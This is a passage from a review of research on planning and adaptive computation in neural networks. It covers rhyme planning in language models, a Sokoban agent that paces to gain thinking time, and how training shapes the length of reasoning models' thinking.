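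In another test, the researchers suppressed both words, added a feature for "green" from a different poem, and tried this edit at each token in turn. The edit changed the line's final word only when they made it at the line break. They also added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the feature seems to have set a target word for the line, overriding the rhyme.

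The position test used a single poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had failed to capture these features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool, a pair of networks. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a hidden state. The description at the line break suggested a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and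 some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain invented details, so the steering result is better evidence of a plan than the description.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Claude's weights are not public, and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, so *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The paper divides planning into forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of a later word at an earlier position, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features at the line break are forward planning, and their effect on "like" is backward planning.

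To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}})$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average hidden state at a given token over 85 first lines with the same rhyme. They added $v$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering at the last word redirected the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, it succeeded about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. In Gemma 2 9B, steering towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

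The new ending alone is weak evidence of planning. Steering at the last word has much the same effect as replacing that word in the prompt, and a model that did not plan ahead would also rhyme with the replacement.

A better test is whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the same model supply a new ending. Only the remaining words of the second line could then make its rhyme more likely. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines made their new rhyme more likely by about as much as ordinary lines did theirs. The topic may explain part of this. After a first line ending in "night", a model might write a second line about stars, which could easily end in "light" without any planning. Still, the result suggests that even models with a billion parameters write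 lines that lead up to their rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's plan for the rhyme at the line break. Steering at that position had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break more closely in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break, an average of eight tokens earlier. These probes did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

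The information was also concentrated at the end of the first line. In Gemma 3, probes at the line break were more accurate than probes one token later, and the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest model had a clear gap.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", copied a hidden state from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the results of patching all layers at once, at either the last word of the first line or the line break.

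| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched this model one layer at a time, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, the effect of patching the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. The rhyme information apparently moves from the last word to the line break, where later tokens get it, so changing the last word above layer 30 has little effect.

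Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed the hidden state at the last word, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme changed 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

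The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Patching shows that information at the line break can redirect the rhyme, but the model might not normally use information from that position. This seems less likely because the last word's influence drops at the same depth.

The two studies' results are compatible because they come from edits at different positions. In most models, later tokens keep reading the rhyme from the word that ends the first line. Steering that word therefore works in all 23 models, while patching the line break has no effect in most of them. The line break also attends to the rhyming word, so a probe can find information about the rhyme in the line break's hidden state even if no later computation uses it.

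Ma and Rui counted only endings, so their result concerns forward planning. They also did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break. Gemma 3 27B may therefore be less of an exception than it appears in the table.

### How planning changes with scale

Choosing between "a" and "an" also requires planning, but only one word ahead, because the choice depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. On a similar task, some of the smaller models calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so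 their errors were not simply failures to work out the next word.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes, so these models apparently had the mechanism but used it too weakly. Steering can reveal a pathway that a model rarely uses unaided, which may explain why Maar and colleagues could use it to change the choice of article in all 23 models, including very small ones.

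The results for couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so steering had not made the earlier words lead up to that rhyme any better.

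This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that even small models write towards their rhyme. However, Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model produced the last word. Strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a small effect of the wording on that word. The test without the first line would detect such an effect.

Hanna and Ameisen also found when the larger models retrieve the rhyme. The models start the second line with little planning. Towards the end of it, features that signal the line is about to end become active and make the models attend to the end of the first line, where they pick up the rhyme's sound. In a few couplets, features for a specific word became active slightly earlier, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night", but these prepared a short phrase and not a whole line.

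How far ahead a model has to prepare may explain why it learns one kind of planning before the other. Working out "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an", so next-token training rewards it immediately. In a couplet, most of the benefit of choosing the rhyme early comes several words later. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning backwards is hard to learn and that models do it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. Training on existing text also supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have chosen "a". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which might create more pressure to plan.

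### Small models that improvise

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next token and the words in between. No feature in this poem met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word.

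The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires an index of 1 near the end of the command. A feature for "1" was already active when the model had to either write a comma or close the bracket. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket, and the program failed. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even between successive tokens.

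Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He added a feature for a word such as "around" there, then let the model write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the feature did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the poem's original rhyme.

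These features came from a search for ones that promote particular output words, so the search could have missed a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore also tested Gemma 2 2B with activation patching, which requires no features. He replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyming word. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states differed measurably, so the line break did contain information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin does not treat this as refuting the Claude result, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger.

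### Planning and the allocation of computation

The Claude and Gemma 3 27B results show that a model can partly settle the content of a line before writing it, and that some positions have a special role. Lindsey and colleagues also observed elsewhere that Claude stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. Like other pre-caching, this uses capacity, not extra computation, and a fixed rule such as "at the end of a line of verse, collect candidate rhymes" would be enough to produce it.

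Lindsey and colleagues regard the active features for both "rabbit" and "habit" as a sign that the model considers multiple alternatives. The suppression experiment shows that "habit" can take over when "rabbit" is removed, but not that the model compared the lines each word would lead to. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens at every step, and two candidate endings could be active in the same way, with the stronger one determining the word the model writes. Even if the model did compare them, it would be choosing what to write, whereas a meta-level choice would be about whether to keep looking for candidates.

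The mechanism in Qwen3 comes closer to controlling computation, because the end-of-line features are an internal state that causes the model to retrieve the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen confirmed this by intervention. But the position in the line triggers this retrieval, and their results give no evidence that it happens earlier when suitable words are rare, which is when preparing the line in advance would help most.

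Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for choosing an article, such as "a" or "an", and for completing couplets. They attribute this separation to how common each task is and how much it matters to the training loss. On that account, models allocate computation to planning out of learned habit.

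## A Sokoban agent that paces to gain thinking time

A game-playing network that runs once per move can get more computation by making moves that accomplish nothing. A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban seems to do this by walking in circles, even though every step lowers its reward.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Even pushing a box onto a target can lose the level, if the box then blocks the only way to another target. The levels in these studies have an 8 by 8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

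*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a recurrent network for such puzzles, called DRC(3,3). Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs the three layers in order three times, so each move gets nine layers of sequential computation. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so the network can continue earlier computation.

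Guez and colleagues gave the network no simulator of the game and no search procedure, so any planning had to be learned through reinforcement learning. To test whether the trained network could use more time, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped hidden state, did not improve.

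In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps to find out what happens during this extra time. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. A two-step loop therefore loses 0.2 points, so looping breaks even if it turns a failure into a success on one level in fifty. The threshold is somewhat higher in practice, because training counts a reward 3% less for each step of delay. The finished network solved 99.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, so pacing on every level would mostly be wasted, and it makes sense only on levels where the agent would otherwise go wrong.

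Reward alone can in principle teach an agent when to pause. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses "thought actions", which change an agent's internal state but not the world. It proves that if an improvement step in training selects several thought actions in a row, each one raises the reward the agent can expect from the same position. A loop in Sokoban that returns the agent to its starting square without moving any boxes has the same effect as a thought action, because it changes only the agent's hidden state.

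### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to look for the agent's plan. The most useful probe reads the hidden state at a square and predicts in which direction, if any, the agent will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions trace a route for each box. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed pushes and false predictions, was 86.4%. It correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

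To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers changed the hidden state $h$ at a square so that the probe would read a different direction. If the probe scores a direction by the weighted sum $p \cdot h$, the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

With $\alpha = 30$ and a current score of 12, for example, the edit adds just enough of $p$ to raise the score by 18. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The box then went in the new direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without an obvious deadlock 82.5% of the time. A similar probe for the agent's own path had much less influence, with rates of 7.1% and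 20.7% on the same two measures, so the plan seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, independently reached the same conclusion with another copy of the network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the hidden state to make the agent take the long one. Edits to the last layer worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits of similar size in random directions. The probe for the agent's path had a strong effect in this study, perhaps because the levels were simpler and the researchers edited several squares at once.

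### What the extra time is for

The agent's plan improves when it has to wait. When Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. They also tested the network at 50 points early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode a plan from its hidden state.

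Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network whose success rate on medium levels rose by 4.7 percentage points when it was given six free thinking steps. With those steps, the agent solved an additional 6.9% of all medium levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. With more than 16 steps, the success rate declined slightly.

In the levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. In one level, it moved a box in a way that later blocked another box from its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that kept the path clear. Extra time therefore helps largely by preventing early pushes that look good but make the level unsolvable.

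### Walking in circles

The agent in these experiments could only move up, down, left or right, so it couldn't choose to stand still, and the researchers imposed the thinking steps. Without them, it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, counting overlapping ones as one.

Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed and a wrong push can do the most damage. The agent's plan was also unusually poor when a cycle began. To check this on hard levels, the researchers paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another level where the agent was not cycling.

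| Measure of the plan, hard levels | Cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score when the cycle starts | 51% | 68% |
| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The first row is good evidence that pacing is selective. The other two are weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room for improvement. A plan at 51% might improve faster than one at 68% even if the agent were walking straight towards a box. On medium levels, plans also improved faster in cycles, by 1.40 points per step compared with 0.84.

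If the agent paces to get more computation, it should pace less when given extra computation without having to move. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution, so the walking itself was evidently unnecessary in these levels.

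A smaller version of the network, with one layer that runs once per move, also paced at the start of levels. Giving it thinking steps removed about 60% of its cycles. A network with no memory between moves could not benefit from pacing, because when it returned to its starting square it would receive the same board as input and repeat the same computation.

### Pauses or changes of direction

An agent can also walk in a circle because its plan changed on the way. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. It had set out before its plan settled, and nothing about the loop suggests that it was pausing to think.

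Changes of plan could account for much of the evidence on cycles. They would be most common early in a level, when the plan is poor and improving quickly. Thinking steps would prevent them by letting the plan settle before the agent moved. The agent would still get extra computation while it walked, but as a by-product of starting on a plan it later dropped.

Retraining gives better evidence that the agent pauses to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues added a "do nothing" action and trained new networks for 800 million steps each. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did it. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including the waits, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so waiting had replaced walking in circles. The count excluded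 steps after the last box an agent managed to place, because an agent that can no longer solve a level circles until time runs out.

An action that changes nothing on the board and lowers the reward can help the agent only by giving it more time to compute. Training therefore favours pauses for thought, and since the waits replaced cycles, many of the cycles probably served the same purpose. The researchers accept that some cycles are accidental. A quarter of the early cycles remained despite the forced thinking steps, and the plan improved no faster during many cycles than at other times.

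The total amount of thinking is harder to explain. Under the rule for the value of computation, an agent should think more when the penalty for each step falls, but these agents did not. One reason may be that halving the penalty reduced the total loss from a pause by much less than half. If the rest of a level is worth 5 points, a 3% discount takes away another 0.15 points for each step of delay, so lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the total loss only from 0.25 to 0.20. The retrained networks also solved only 60% to 70% of medium levels, so they may not have learned the best trade-off.

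As with Adaptive Computation Time, each penalty required a new network, because a trained agent receives only the board as input, not the penalty. The experiment shows which behaviour training rewards at each penalty, but it gives no evidence that a trained agent takes the penalty into account when it decides whether to pace.

### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, traced how the network's weights produce a plan. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board, and many have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The researchers call one such number, taken across all squares, a path channel, and they identified 59 of these among the network's 96 channels. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by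 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

The network starts a path at each box and each target. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, the channel takes a negative value there. The same kernels pass this value back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that another route can develop. Bush and colleagues had already suspected, from watching how the plans grew, that the network searches from both ends.

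Extra time helps because the kernels extend a path by only a few squares per tick, so a long route needs more ticks than the three that come with one move. A loop of two moves provides six. This slow extension also fits the earlier finding that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

The number of thinking steps the network needed to solve a level was not clearly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. A possible reason is that A* examines positions one after another, while the network extends paths all over the board at once. The work A* does grows with the number of possibilities it has to rule out, but the network's time should depend more on how long the paths are and how often they run into obstacles.

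The first study found no sign that the network held rival plans at the same time and compared them, but the second found a limited form of comparison. Where two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those paths suppress each other until only one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both channels were active at first, but within two steps only the slightly stronger one was. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two channels, both stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

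Here the network compares the strength of two signals, and the step penalty is not part of the comparison. A longer path does not have a weaker signal. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path connects the box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

None of the mechanisms they describe starts a cycle. In the first study, a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network therefore seems to have little or no internal record that it is pacing. It might still have a signal that its plan is unfinished, which could keep the agent from pushing boxes until a path is complete. Until researchers find and test such a signal, pacing does not meet the internal cause criterion.

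### An agent that can imagine a route

The Sokoban agent had to use ordinary moves to gain thinking time. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent with a separate action for thinking. This agent moved through a maze of 16 squares to find a hidden reward. Each time it reached the reward, it was moved to a random square and had to find its way back. An episode lasted 20 seconds of simulated time and each move took 400 milliseconds, so the agent could make at most 50 moves.

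Instead of moving, the agent could spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, in which the network simulated up to eight moves. It chose each move as it would in the real maze and predicted where that move would lead. It then received the simulated moves as input, along with whether they reached the goal. Ten rollouts took as long as three moves, so they were worth running only if they shortened the path to the goal by more than three moves.

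The designers built in the rollout, but the network, like a halting unit, learned from training when to use it. About 30% of its actions were rollouts, which took up roughly a tenth of its time. It ran more of them just after landing on a new square and when it was far from the goal. People who played the same game also took longer to respond in these situations. The correlation between their thinking time and the network's probability of a rollout was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance to the goal.

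The rollouts helped the agent. When the researchers prevented them, it collected fewer rewards, even though it had more time to move. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the agent had trained with rollouts and might cope badly without them. But it also did worse when it ran the same number of rollouts at random times, so it had learned when they were useful. The content of the rollouts also mattered. When the researchers forced the agent to run more of them before setting out, it reached the goal in fewer moves, but this effect was much weaker if they withheld the results.

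The agent also responded to the result of a rollout. The researchers put it in the same maze, on the same square and with the same hidden state, and gave it either a rollout that reached the goal or one that did not. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. The agent was also less likely to run another rollout after a success than after a failure, so changing the result of a computation affected whether it kept computing. There is no comparable experiment on the Sokoban agent.

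An agent that weighed the value of further computation would stop after a success, since another rollout is unlikely to improve on a route that already reaches the goal. An agent following a simple learned rule, "imagine again until a route works", would behave in much the same way. The agent's use of rollouts also declined over training, as it learned to choose good moves without them, and smaller networks often used more of them than larger ones. One would expect both trends if training adjusts the number of rollouts to how much they help. Each rollout took 120 milliseconds throughout, so the agent could have learned how often a rollout of that length is worthwhile without representing the time it takes.

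## How long reasoning models think

A reasoning model produces thinking tokens until it generates a special marker that ends the thinking, and then it writes its answer. As in PonderNet, the thinking has some probability of ending at every step, but a reasoning model has no separate halting unit. The marker is part of the model's vocabulary, and the model selects it in the same way as any other token. If the marker's probability were 1 in 8,000 at every token, the thinking would last 8,000 tokens on average, and doubling the probability would halve that. How long a model thinks therefore depends on how training changes the probabilities of the marker and of the words that delay it.

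### Rewarding the answer and not the length

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a language model that had learned only next-token prediction. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The prompt asked the model to reason first but didn't specify a length. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made the better ones more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew to thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

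Such a reward can lengthen a model's thinking even though it doesn't depend on length. If responses that include a check or a second approach are right more often, training raises the probability of the words that begin one, such as "wait". The reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so there is little pressure to keep responses short. Without the ponder cost, Graves's networks would also have had little pressure to use fewer steps.

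DeepSeek's engineers limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. Length and accuracy both jumped when the limit doubled, which suggests that the old limit had been restricting the model's performance. The training algorithm can also discourage length. An older algorithm called PPO subtracts a small amount from the reward at every token for departing from the original model, and the DeepSeek researchers point out that this may implicitly penalise long responses.

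Extra length does not produce better answers by itself. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding long responses directly made responses substantially longer but left accuracy about the same.

### A bias towards long wrong answers

Part of the growth in such models may come from the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. It samples $G$ responses to a question, gives each a reward $R_i$, and compares each reward with the average of the group. Leaving out a limit on the size of each change, training maximises

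$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i\,\frac{\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\cdots+\rho_{i,n_i}}{n_i}, \qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the old one. Training raises $\rho$ for responses that score above average and lowers it for the rest.

The problem is the division by $n_i$. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the correct ones have $\hat{A} = 1$ and the wrong ones have $\hat{A} = -1$. If the wrong ones have 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, each token gets a push of $-0.001$ in the first and only $-0.00025$ in the second. The longer wrong response is therefore discouraged only a quarter as much per token as the shorter one. The effect is reversed among correct responses, where shorter ones get a stronger push per token.

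Liu and colleagues removed this division. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using each formula. Responses grew longer under both formulas as the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under the original formula but largely stopped growing under the corrected one. On the test sets, the corrected formula made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy.

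So the bias accounts for some of the growth but not all of it. How much it contributed to R1-Zero is unclear, partly because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in a single GRPO step, because right and wrong responses push length in opposite directions by roughly equal amounts, and that it is larger in GSPO, a later method. When most responses are wrong, the net effect is to make responses longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes longer responses on hard training questions to the division by length. A model's usual thinking length may therefore depend in part on how hard its training questions were.

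### Putting a price on thinking

Engineers who want shorter thinking can subtract a penalty for every token from the reward:

$$R = c - \lambda L$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the number of thinking tokens and $\lambda$ is the price of each. If training works perfectly, the model continues only while the next token adds more than $\lambda$ to the chance of a correct answer, which is the rule for the value of computation.

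The effect of a length penalty depends on which responses it applies to. If a model gets a question wrong in all 16 attempts and there is no penalty, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If the penalty applies to all responses, the shortest wrong one gets the highest reward, so the model learns to give up quickly on similar questions. This is the right behaviour for questions the model can't solve, but it does harm if a longer attempt would have worked. Engineers can avoid this harm by penalising length only in correct responses, but then the model has no incentive to give up on questions it can't solve.

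A coarser approach trains the model to choose between thinking first and answering immediately. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and thinking subtracts 0.1. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time without thinking and 97% with it, the expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.87, so training favours answering immediately. If the rates are 40% and 80%, the expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.7, so training favours thinking. Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model that makes this kind of choice, selecting one of three modes with its first token. As with Adaptive Computation Time, the penalty applies only during training, so changing it requires more training.

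*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model on MiniF2F, a benchmark of theorems whose proofs software can check. The model solved 36.4% of the theorems when it made several attempts without thinking, compared with 34.8% when it made one attempt with thinking. The attempts without thinking used about a quarter as many tokens.

### Does the length fit the need?

DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero that also learned from written examples, averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on 2024 mathematics competition problems. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It tends to use fewer than 100 for questions like "1+1=?". However, its training data included short example answers to this kind of sum, so it may just be imitating them.

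These figures relate length to difficulty, but the criterion of fit is whether length follows the gain from thinking. Researchers can estimate that gain by also running the model with thinking switched off. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* with Qwen3-235B, an open model that can run in either mode, on date problems of increasing difficulty. The harder problems require counting days over long periods and handling leap years.

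| Difficulty | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Gain in points | Words of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.87% | 99.41% | 3.54 | 162 |
| 2 | 95.52% | 97.61% | 2.09 | 535 |
| 3 | 32.24% | 52.54% | 20.30 | 2,256 |
| 4 | 14.63% | 47.76% | 33.13 | 2,625 |
| 5 | 8.66% | 45.37% | 36.71 | 3,079 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking soon becomes useless on the hardest problems, because accuracy falls to about 50% or lower however long the model thinks. But the gain from thinking rises with the length of thinking, except between the first two levels. On school mathematics, the gain also grew from 3 points to 17 as the thinking grew from 256 words to 890. The length of thinking therefore matches the gain fairly well.

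But the comparison covers all the thinking together, so most of any one response could still be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models and found that thinking made responses to simple questions five to twenty times longer, but improved them little or not at all once a model had more than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Some reasoning lengths are hard to explain by either the difficulty of the problem or the benefit of thinking longer. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, even though the second task includes the first. It was also less accurate on the second task.

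### Giving up on the hardest puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose size they could control, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The models thought longer as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that they thought less, though they were well below their token limits. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

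A widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the puzzles caused many of the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and writing them all out can exceed a model's output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study also had no solution. In the reply's tests, several models solved the 15-disk version when asked to write a short program that prints the moves instead of listing every move themselves.

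The reply is mainly about accuracy, but it also affects how to interpret the models' effort. Under the rule for the value of computation, a puzzle deserves little thought if it has no solution or if its solution is too long to write down. Shorter thinking on the largest puzzles could therefore be a sensible response to low expected gain, or it could be a failure to persist. Token counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to make the models think longer on the same puzzles and see whether they solved more of them.

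### Comparisons with human response times

People also take longer over harder problems, so their times give a standard for comparison that does not depend on the models. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven kinds, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. They timed the people and counted the models' thinking tokens, as MIT News describes in *The cost of thinking*. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's times and the model's token counts averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 between kinds. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven averages.

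In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the correlations do not show what causes them. They changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy reasoning about 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of the reasoning may reflect a learned style more than an allocation of resources.

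Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The setting changed the length of the models' thinking only modestly, and hardly at all on arithmetic. The correlation between this length and the time people took also stayed the same. They infer that training fixes how the models divide their thinking between problems, while the setting limits how long they can think. Length also tracked small differences in difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version of a sum produced more tokens. For the larger model, as for people, carrying a digit made a clear difference when the sum was written in numerals but not in words.

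This makes a general habit of verbosity an unlikely explanation, but the models could still be writing out each step by habit. A sum with a carry has an extra step, so it produces more tokens even if nothing regulates length. The match with people also varies by task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match on problems that require inferring an explanation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words, although one model, o4-mini, did show one.

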